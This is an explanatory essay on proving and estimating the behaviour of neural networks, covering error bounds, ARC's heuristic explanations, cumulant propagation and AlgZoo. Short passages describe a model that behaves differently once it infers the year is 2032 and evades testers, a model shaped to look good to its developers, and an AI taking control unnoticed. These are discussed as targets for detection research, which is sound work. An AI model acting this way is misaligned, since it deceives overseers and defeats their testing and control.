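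The two fields also differ in whether anyone can choose the tolerance (this comparison is an inference). When an analyst composes moduli, each lemma holds for every tolerance, so the analyst can always demand a stricter one at the start. A wasteful modulus makes the demand stricter than necessary, but the analyst can still meet it. In a trained network, the errors are fixed. If the calculation requires a layer to match its explanation to within 0.0000003 and the layer matches only to within 0.001, the calculation gives no guarantee.

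### Ten layers

Suppose that an explanation covers a network with ten layers. Its description of each layer is wrong by at most 0.001, and each layer can magnify an incoming error by at most 3. This factor is the layer's gain, or Lipschitz constant. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* writes out the rule for combining the two: the error after a layer is at most the gain times the error before it, plus the layer's own error. The bound is 0.001 after one layer, 0.004 after two and 0.013 after three. After ten layers it is

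0.001 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^9) ≈ 29.5.

Two thirds of this total comes from the first layer's error, which the nine later layers magnify. If the right answer leads by 5, the bound is small enough for eight layers (about 3.3) but too large for nine (about 9.8).

If the errors are independent and average out to zero, and the typical gain is 1, they add up like random steps to a total of about √10 × 0.001, or 0.003. The worst case is over 9,000 times larger. Most of this difference comes from the gain, since with a gain of 1 the total would be only 0.01 even if all ten errors pointed in the same direction.

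Both figures can be true of the same network. A layer magnifies an error by 3 only if the error points in the direction that the layer stretches most. Activations have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a random error lies mostly in other directions. To reach 29.5, the errors would have to line up with the most stretched direction in layer after layer.

### Four matrices in one attention head

Worst-case errors grow in a similar way inside a single head of the Max-of-K models. The attention table is the product of four matrices. To avoid multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues removed the largest one or two patterns from each matrix, handled those exactly, and looked for a bound on the product of the four remainders.

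In the model examined most closely, this product changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, measured before the head rescales the scores. An increase of 1 in a token's size corresponds to about 7 points on that scale, so the true error is equivalent to at most about a quarter of a unit of token size. The bounds on this error depend heavily on when one multiplies the factors.

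| Method | Bound on the error | In units of token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out, then use the gain of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the gains of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is quick to compute and never smaller than the gain. It is only two and a half to three times larger for each of these matrices, but over four matrices these factors multiply to about 64. Since tokens run from 0 to 63, an error of 390 units could reverse any comparison between them, so the accuracy bound is trivial. Gross and colleagues consider an error of 43 units still usable.

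They also tested whether they had overlooked a pattern in the leftovers by replacing the entries with random values from the same distribution. The largest difference then averaged 1.31. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers are not entirely random, but they are much closer to random than to the worst case. Structureless error is a leftover for which no shorter description is known.

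In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides on the project, Gross lists unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck. Gross adds that most existing work glosses over it, and asks whether we even want an explanation of it. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to add up across layers. They support this by citing results on error correction in untrained, randomly initialised networks. The conjecture fits badly with their view that difficulty in finding proofs is difficulty in understanding networks, because here there may be nothing left to understand.

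### Proving that there is no pattern

One way to show that the errors don't line up would be to prove directly that they have no pattern. ARC compares this to proving that π is normal, meaning that every block of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. If we treat the digits of π as random, our best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. But ARC describes a proof that π is normal as out of reach, and none seems to have appeared since.

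A proof has to exclude every pattern that would upset the count, including those nobody has thought of. Having no reason to expect a pattern can justify a guess, but a proof can't use it as a premise. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal, but this doesn't settle whether π is one of the exceptions. Mathematicians can prove normality for 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, but only because its digits follow a simple rule that the proof can use to show they are evenly spread.

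The leftover matrices pose a similar problem. For matrices with random entries, we can prove that errors very rarely line up. But these matrices come from training, so a proof about one network has to allow for the possibility that they are exceptions. Unlike the digits of π, the matrices are finite, so we can prove whether errors line up by multiplying them out and checking, but there may be no short proof.

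The same problem affects explanations that seem complete. ARC's example is an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds another curve detector in a later layer. Guaranteeing how the later neuron behaves would require a proof that no other neuron cancels the signal from the earlier one. Researchers normally assume that no neuron does this until someone finds one that does. ARC proposes to build on such assumptions and produce estimates instead of proofs.

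### Multiplying out and looking for structure

To keep the proof, one can try to analyse products of matrices instead of the individual factors. For the four matrices, this lowers the bound from 43 to 10.7, or to the exact 1.85. But the short proof was meant to avoid multiplying the matrices out. The "max row-diff" method is a compromise that gives 5.67 without multiplying out all four. A version that needs even less computation, an amount proportional to the number of weights, gives 97. When Gross and colleagues replaced max row-diff with this version, the accuracy they could guarantee for this model fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

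The method is less useful across the layers of a deep network. Nonlinear steps such as ReLU and softmax separate the layers, so there is no single table to multiply out. One would have to examine the combined function of several layers on all their possible inputs, which gets closer to brute force with each layer added.

Finding the missing structure can help much more, as it did when Wu and colleagues worked out how the neurons in their group networks fit together. But there has to be structure to find, and the test with random entries suggests that little remains in the attention matrices. In general, a researcher can't know whether an unexplained part has no pattern or one that nobody has noticed.

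### Training networks with a low gain

Instead of explaining the rest of a network's behavior, one can train a network whose unexplained behavior adds less to the worst-case error. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that models with similar performance can differ markedly in how easy they are to certify, so one can often choose a model that is easier to certify. Lowering the gain seems a good first step, since reducing it from 3 to 1 in the ten-layer example lowers the bound from 29.5 to 0.01.

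*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that computing the exact gain of a whole network is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Multiplying the gains of the layers gives an upper bound, which becomes meaningful if training forces every linear layer to have a gain of 1.

In such a network, no score can move farther than the input does. So if the top score leads by 2, no change to the input smaller than 1 can alter the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying an answer this way takes only one run of the network. Size alone is not the obstacle, since Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to image classifiers with one to two billion weights.

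Worst-case errors are harder to limit in transformers. In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so even a block with a gain of 1 can double an error, and this can happen at every block. Ordinary attention has no finite gain if the activations can be arbitrarily large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced the addition with a weighted average, rescaled the attention scores and limited the size of the weights throughout training.

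A language model with 145 million weights and a total gain of at most 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required larger weights, which raised the bound on the gain to 10^264. A proof miner could publish that bound, but its guarantee would cover only input changes far smaller than the rounding errors in the calculation. This larger-weight model does not seem to behave like its worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model.

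The trade-off is less severe for small networks. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, and their method lowered the bound on the gain from 7,619 to 15.2. But even a network with a very low gain can be impossible to understand, because limiting the gain reduces how much errors grow but doesn't reduce how much the explanation leaves out.

Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the quantity that training minimises. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that this made a controller for a quadrotor drone five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The benefit depends on the task. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) certified 78% accuracy on handwritten digits with one such method but almost nothing on small colour photographs. Training on deliberately altered images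 worked better for the photographs, with 94% certification for small changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that compares such training methods under a short time limit, because verifying a single case can otherwise take days. These guarantees mostly concern inputs near a given one and don't use an explanation of the network.

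### Training the explanation

One can also leave the network alone and train the explanation to fit it better. Researchers often explain a language model by studying a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but describes only one layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound the worst-case gap between such stand-ins and the model. For each sentence, they bounded the gap over a region of activations meant to cover versions of the sentence with words replaced by synonyms.

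In GPT-2, an older language model, the gap grew in later layers. Loose proofs don't fully explain this, because a search for bad cases also found larger actual gaps there. Retraining the stand-in for layer 6 with a penalty on the whole set of possible errors reduced the certified gap by about 90%. The retrained stand-in also used 81% fewer features at a time. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive every rewording. The researchers attribute this partly to the model, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of sentences when one word is replaced by a synonym.

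The bound falls only in proportion to the errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the ten-layer example, a 90% reduction in error, which is large for one layer, would lower the bound from 29.5 to about 3, and two more layers, each with a gain of 3, would bring it back to about 27.

### Proving less

When a proof yields no rate of convergence, proof miners often settle for metastability, a weaker statement. For networks, the natural weaker statements concern a single layer or a limited region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff's certificates are limited in both ways. Metastability implies convergence in classical logic, but separate certificates for ten layers imply nothing about the whole network until they are connected. Connecting them multiplies the layers' gains, the factors by which each layer can amplify an error.

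Restricting the inputs can make the connection easier, because a layer may magnify errors much less on the activations that actually occur. If the gain in the ten-layer example were at most 1.2 within some region, the worst-case total error would be about 0.026 instead of 29.5. But one must also prove that the activations stay inside the region. Ladner and Althoff propose drawing a box around the activations that enter each block and proving that the block sends everything in its box into the next one, so that each proof covers one block rather than the whole model. They have not yet managed this for GPT-2, because the boxes for which they can certify a small gap are still too small to fit together, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Enlarging a box can only increase the worst-case gap inside it.

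## Estimates that assume independence instead of proving it

A proof miner who can't get a rate of convergence proves something weaker, such as metastability. ARC instead keeps the original question, such as how often a network answers correctly, and accepts an answer that may be wrong. The comparison with proof mining is an inference.

If the loss never increases, for example, proof mining guarantees a window of steps, by a certain point in training, in which the loss hardly changes. An estimate could instead give the step after which the loss hardly changes again. An engineer would much rather know that step, but might later have to withdraw the estimate.

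ARC thinks provable guarantees won't work for large networks in the long run, because allowing for the worst case in every possible interaction makes the bound too loose. ARC instead assumes that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and makes its best guess on that basis. It calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. Under this assumption, structureless errors may partly cancel, giving a total of about 0.003 instead of 29.5 in the ten-layer example.

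ARC tried this on Gross and colleagues' Max-of-K model. Its estimator roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the results are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. But an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy, which a proved lower bound can't be.

### Prime factors as coin tosses

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC shows how an estimate can treat a fixed sequence as if it were random. His example is estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors (so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three).

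Winer assumes that about half of the numbers have an even count, and that one number's count can't be predicted from another's. The first guess is therefore 50%. Suppose we then check the numbers from 1 to 8 and find three even counts and five odd ones. Under Winer's assumption, we have learned only about these eight numbers, so the guess falls by about a billionth. If we instead treated the eight as typical, we would lower the guess to 37.5%.

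ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. A mechanistic estimator can still use randomly chosen cases, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to the rest.

Such an estimate could be very inaccurate if the assumptions were false. Winer wrote that mathematicians had proved the first assumption but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis implies that the surplus of even or odd counts up to N grows barely faster than √N, much as in a series of coin tosses. One can make the estimate without proving either assumption, but then one can't be sure how accurate it is.

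### Surprise accounting

To judge a proof about a network, one has to weigh its length against its tightness, which have different units. Surprise accounting measures both sides of a heuristic explanation in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing on heads has a surprise of one bit. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation.

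The first term counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out, and corresponds to proof length. The second corresponds to tightness.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

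If we know nothing about the circuit, each of these outputs is like a coin toss that came up heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Pair each connection in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. Without knowing which gates are AND and which are OR, we should expect this correlation to halve at each of the three layers of gates, which leaves −0.125 at the last layer. This raises the estimated probability of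 TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Describing the 15 pairs takes 15 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, and "A or not-A" is always true.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
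| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last of these three explanations is a proof. ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to always be a proof. For example, treating the output as random is probably the best anyone can do for a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function.

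ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation, so there is no further structure to find. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into it. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Under this method, if a network has simply memorised some facts, a lookup table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

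ARC hopes to find explanations of networks automatically by using gradient descent to minimise total surprise. The circuit suggests a difficulty that ARC doesn't raise. The pattern of NOTs lowers total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, but the step that lowers it by 84 bits depends on that pattern. A search that kept only clear improvements might stop at the OR gate.

### Matching random sampling

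Since 2025, ARC has used random sampling as the standard its estimates have to meet. If we run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 inputs and an output that is 0 or 1 about equally often, the typical error is 0.005.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple version. For every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, at most about as long as the list of weights. Given both the weights and the explanation, the estimator must satisfy three conditions for every ε:

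1. It takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, apart from a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error of sampling.
3. It is mechanistic.

The explanation is advice for a program, and people may find it as incomprehensible as the network. This differs greatly from most interpretability research, which aims for partial explanations that people can understand.

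The third condition has no formal definition, so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement. But ARC can't drop the condition, because ordinary sampling would then meet the standard.

In the simple version, the explanation could just be the network's average output, which the estimator would only have to copy. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. For a randomly chosen c, the estimator has to give the average output over all x. Its squared error, averaged over c, must match that of sampling. If c has 50 bits, there are about 10^15 of these averages. An explanation with room for a billion numbers can't list them all, so it has to contain something that helps with most contexts, such as a description of how the network computes. The estimator may still do badly on a few contexts.

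ARC argues that when a circuit's behavior differs from the independence-based estimate by more than chance would explain, there must be a reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits would output 1 half the time if its parts were unrelated, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to detect the difference. The reason might be that several gates share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. An explanation can include this correlation, and the estimator can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

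Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit gives 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation then only has to specify which bits matter, and the estimator uses its running time to check the combinations.

### Carrying statistics through the layers

Random networks are a special case that needs no explanation, because training has put no structure into their weights. In the principle's terms, the weights are the context. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for MLPs, networks made only of MLP layers. It estimates a network's average output for one particular set of weights when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

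Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs an input through the network. It keeps a summary of how the activations at each layer are distributed and works out the next layer's summary from it. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and the covariances, which measure how strongly two activations vary together. Higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The calculation runs as follows:

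1. At the input, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiplying by the weights turns activations into weighted sums, and an exact rule gives the cumulants of the sums. The mean of a weighted sum, for instance, is the weighted sum of the means.
3. For the nonlinear function, the method uses a series of polynomials (a Hermite expansion) and drops the terms that should be small. The estimate stops being exact here.
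4. The same two operations continue, layer by layer, up to a chosen order K of cumulants. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

A made-up network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, illustrates what the summary captures. One neuron computes ReLU(X₁) and another computes ReLU(0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂). A third neuron subtracts the second result from the first and applies ReLU again. We want the third neuron's average output.

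Each of the first two neurons has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 after ReLU. If we treat them as independent, their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If we also assume that the difference is normally distributed, we estimate a final average of 0.329. But both neurons depend on X₁, which gives them a covariance of 0.180. Including it lowers the variance of the difference to 0.322 and the estimate to 0.227.

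The exact answer is 0.178. The calculation now includes most of the relation between the neurons, but the difference is not normally distributed, because it is exactly 0 whenever both neurons receive negative numbers, which happens about 35% of the time. Describing this would require higher cumulants.

Wide networks are easier because each neuron adds up many terms, and the sum is usually close to normally distributed. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms with higher powers of it quickly become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink like this, so Wu and colleagues had to separately treat terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without this correction, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

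### A proof about the average network

For a network of width n, running one input takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling therefore needs about n²/ε² operations for a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved in May 2026 that a version of cumulant propagation needs only about n/ε². Ignoring constant factors, that is a thousand times fewer operations for a width of 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows, that the weights are independent random numbers, and that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. They expect to be able to remove the polynomial condition. The theorem also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n², so the advantage applies only to fairly accurate estimates. At width 256, sampling needs about 65,000 samples to reach ε² = 1/n². For less accurate estimates, they proved that a simpler version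 of the method matches sampling up to a constant factor.

They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 2^34 samples (about 17 billion) to estimate the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, they were mostly 10 to 100 times more efficient, and in some cases more than 100 times. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough, and deeper networks have to be wider.

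The theorem is about the method's average squared error over random weights, so the estimate for any one network can still be wrong. At most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the theorem doesn't identify them. Similarly, Borel's theorem proves that almost all real numbers are normal without identifying the exceptions.

By contrast, Gross and colleagues' proof holds for all weights, including those of trained networks. An average over random weights doesn't cover trained networks, because training selects weights that aren't random.

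In 2026 ARC also turned the problem into a public contest with prizes. According to AIcrowd, which hosts it, ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and the organisers expected that contestants could improve them significantly. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of width 1,024, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

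In *Everything we tried*, a contestant called 504aldo reported a score about 200 times better than pure sampling's on these wider networks. The score combines error and computation. The published algorithm for third-order cumulants would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so 504aldo spent much of the effort compressing the algorithm. An AI model wrote the code.

504aldo removed about half of the remaining error by noticing that part of the fourth-order cumulants is roughly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. Why this holds is an open question. 504aldo fitted the constants on eight networks and used them on others, which works but arguably breaks ARC's rule against extrapolation.

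### Rare failures

ARC wants to beat sampling mainly because some failures are too rare to show up in a sample. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could put future dates on the newspaper articles it reads, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies. The failure would be extremely rare in testing and would become common in 2032.

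With an estimator for small probabilities, the testers could randomise the details they can't predict, such as the name of the president, and estimate how often the model would fail across all such articles. They would not have to produce a single convincing one. Someone in Hilton's audience asked why the probability of failure on one distribution should be much of a guide to the probability on another. Hilton replied that any method that trains a model on difficult cases faces the same problem, since someone has to think of plausible situations first.

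In ARC's simplest illustration, a failure happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of failure is 10^(−18). Measuring this by sampling would take about 10^18 inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A guarantee would have to allow for that possibility, whereas ARC's estimate would assume independence because a search for a connection had found none.

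The approach works well on random networks. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output exceeds 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. The typical error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, where that many samples would almost always include no output above 3.

The evidence is weaker for trained models. Hilton describes experiments with transformers of one to four layers, where the rare event was the model ranking some arbitrary token first. The best method that used the model's internals split the activations at the last hidden layer into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, as though they were independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. Importance sampling needs no explanation of the network, but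 Hilton doubts that it would work in the worst case, since it still has to find inputs that trigger the rare event.

### The problem of finding explanations

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good explanation exists, so ARC has a second version called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes about as long, has access to the same random choices, and builds up the explanation while training builds up the weights. If this is true, training and explaining a network would together take roughly twice as long as training it alone.

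Winer gives a reason to watch the training instead of analysing the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, anyone who hadn't seen how the weights were produced couldn't feasibly explain them.

ARC also accepts explanations that the estimator can't check. Suppose a training algorithm tried many settings of the weights and kept one whose average output was unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm that observed the search could report this but might have no short proof of it, so the estimator would have to use the report without checking it. A version with checkable explanations would take longer by a factor equal to the size of the weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. A wrong explanation could make ARC's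 estimate too high or too low, whereas in Gross and colleagues' work it leads to a low but valid bound.

The estimator is only one part of ARC's plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. According to Winer's overview, ARC still lacks a general way to describe the structure that training creates, and it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

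Real data adds a further difficulty, because no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. Winer proposes learning such facts from samples but keeping the analysis of the model mechanistic, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. This distinction is less clear when other AI systems write part of the input.

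Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so gradient descent could find both. Christiano thinks the second bet has a less than even chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

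A commenter on the post questioned whether success would help with safety. Whether a model acts as people intend depends on what they meant, what they knew and whom the action affects. The weights don't determine any of this, so even with a complete account of the computation, someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

This objection seems right but limited. An estimator can only estimate a quantity that someone has defined precisely, and Winer calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. But the objection doesn't apply to quantities that are already well defined, such as how often a model wins at chess.

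Another commenter asked how an explanation that nobody can read would reveal that a chess program had stopped trying to win. Christiano answered that the estimated probability of winning would be lower in the games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation has to include whatever causes the losses. To catch a model that was trying to take control, one could similarly estimate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. He conceded that a model could take over in a way that investigators would not notice, and that dealing with this would require further philosophical work.

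These replies all depend on ARC being able to explain trained networks, which it can't yet do even for the simplest ones. Christiano says explaining the small AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

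## Limits for large models

Premise 5 is that explanations still lead to useful guarantees when the network is large. It could fail because nobody understands the network, because no short proof exists, because nobody can state the claim formally, or because the network is too big for the available methods. An AI system that writes proofs would help with only some of these problems.

### From 10 parameters to 432

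The AlgZoo models are tiny, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights, in the cases below). ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes attempts to understand three of them, each trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These three are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a short list of activations called the hidden state. At each step, the network multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, adds the new number times another set of weights, and applies ReLU. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden state into a score for each position.

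The smallest of the three models has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's researchers built a version by hand that is always right. Its final hidden state has two values, ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first position's score is the first value minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second position's score is the negative of that. The first position has the higher score exactly when x₀ is smaller, which is a complete proof that the model is correct for all pairs of real numbers.

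The trained network comes close to this. The researchers divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each, the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, the larger coefficient is the one needed for the right answer. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, so the coefficients there should be equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,000. The network is therefore wrong only in two slivers next to the line. These make up about 1/13,000 of the plane, very close to the measured error rate.

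The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. It has too many regions for a region-by-region check to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as random sampling, and the researchers think they "more-or-less" understand the network.

The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. It applies ReLU 160 times per input, which allows up to 2^160 combinations of cases. Many of these can't occur, but checking the rest one by one is still infeasible. The researchers looked instead for neurons with a simple description. The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far (or 0, if every number is negative). At each step, neuron 2 takes the value of the previous sum, and neuron 4 takes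 the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons compute a similar maximum minus the latest number, and two of them leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving out a number matters only if it was the largest, when the maximum drops to the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it needs 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the 11 neurons they had not explained have many strong connections, and the researchers had not worked out how much their own approximations matter.

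ARC therefore posed the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million. Sampling that many runs gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

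Nobody appears to have met the challenge. In mid-November 2026, ARC's blog listed no post reporting a solution. The most detailed outside attempt seems to be by Martin Keane, who worked out which ReLUs are active depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. Once that pattern is known, the network's steps are linear and combine into a single table. Keane's code computes the final hidden state from only the two largest numbers, and Keane writes that there is "definitely more to the picture".

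ARC's success with random networks doesn't transfer directly to trained ones. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method tracks only the simplest departures from normal distributions, but specific complicated departures can matter much more in a trained network. ARC hopes that some form of advice, updated at every training step, could identify which departures the estimator should track. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

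The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove useful bounds for it. Gross and colleagues proved such bounds for a Max-of-4 transformer with about 8,000 weights. Its only nonlinear step is one softmax, and three tables describe nearly everything it does. The 432-parameter network, by contrast, applies the same weights ten times in a row, with ReLU in between.

### Networks built from logic puzzles

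Even a network that researchers understand completely may have no short proof of how it behaves. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃".

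A simple version of the construction needs only one hidden layer. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true.

1. For the clause above, one unit computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
2. For each variable, a pair of units measures how far the input is from the nearer of 0 and 1.
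3. The output is the sum of the clause units plus m times the sum of these distances.

If some choice makes every clause true, the network outputs 0 on that input. Otherwise, the output is at least 1 on every input. Moving all inputs to the nearest 0 or 1 can't raise the output, because each of the m clause units rises by at most the distance moved, and the penalty falls by m times that distance. After the move, at least one clause is false, so the output is at least 1, and it was at least 1 before the move too. The claim "the output is above 1/2 for all inputs" is therefore true exactly when no choice makes every clause true.

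A single input can refute the claim, but a proof has to rule out all 2^n choices for the n variables. Unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true robustness claims of this kind have no polynomial-length proof in any system whose proofs a computer can check efficiently, whatever lemmas it uses. A small tolerance, which helped with exact real numbers, doesn't help here because the smallest output is either 0 or at least 1.

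Nobody has proved that NP ≠ coNP, which would imply that P ≠ NP. It is still open whether some formulas need very long proofs even in a fairly weak system, whose formulas have limited nesting and can count only modulo a fixed prime (Go Check Yourself, *Complexity theory and proof complexity*, 2026). In November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, the analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Researchers had considered this a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

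### After the exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026, many results about hard problems relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes, apart from a polynomial factor, about

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

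steps, where C is a constant. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. Both have machine-checked proofs.

NP-hardness doesn't depend on ETH, so the argument about NP and coNP still holds. Any result that used ETH to show that verifying some kind of network takes exponential time is now unsupported, though its conclusion may still be true. As Fortnow points out, refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute what people derived from it. The same applies to results based on the strong version, SETH, which was refuted along with ETH.

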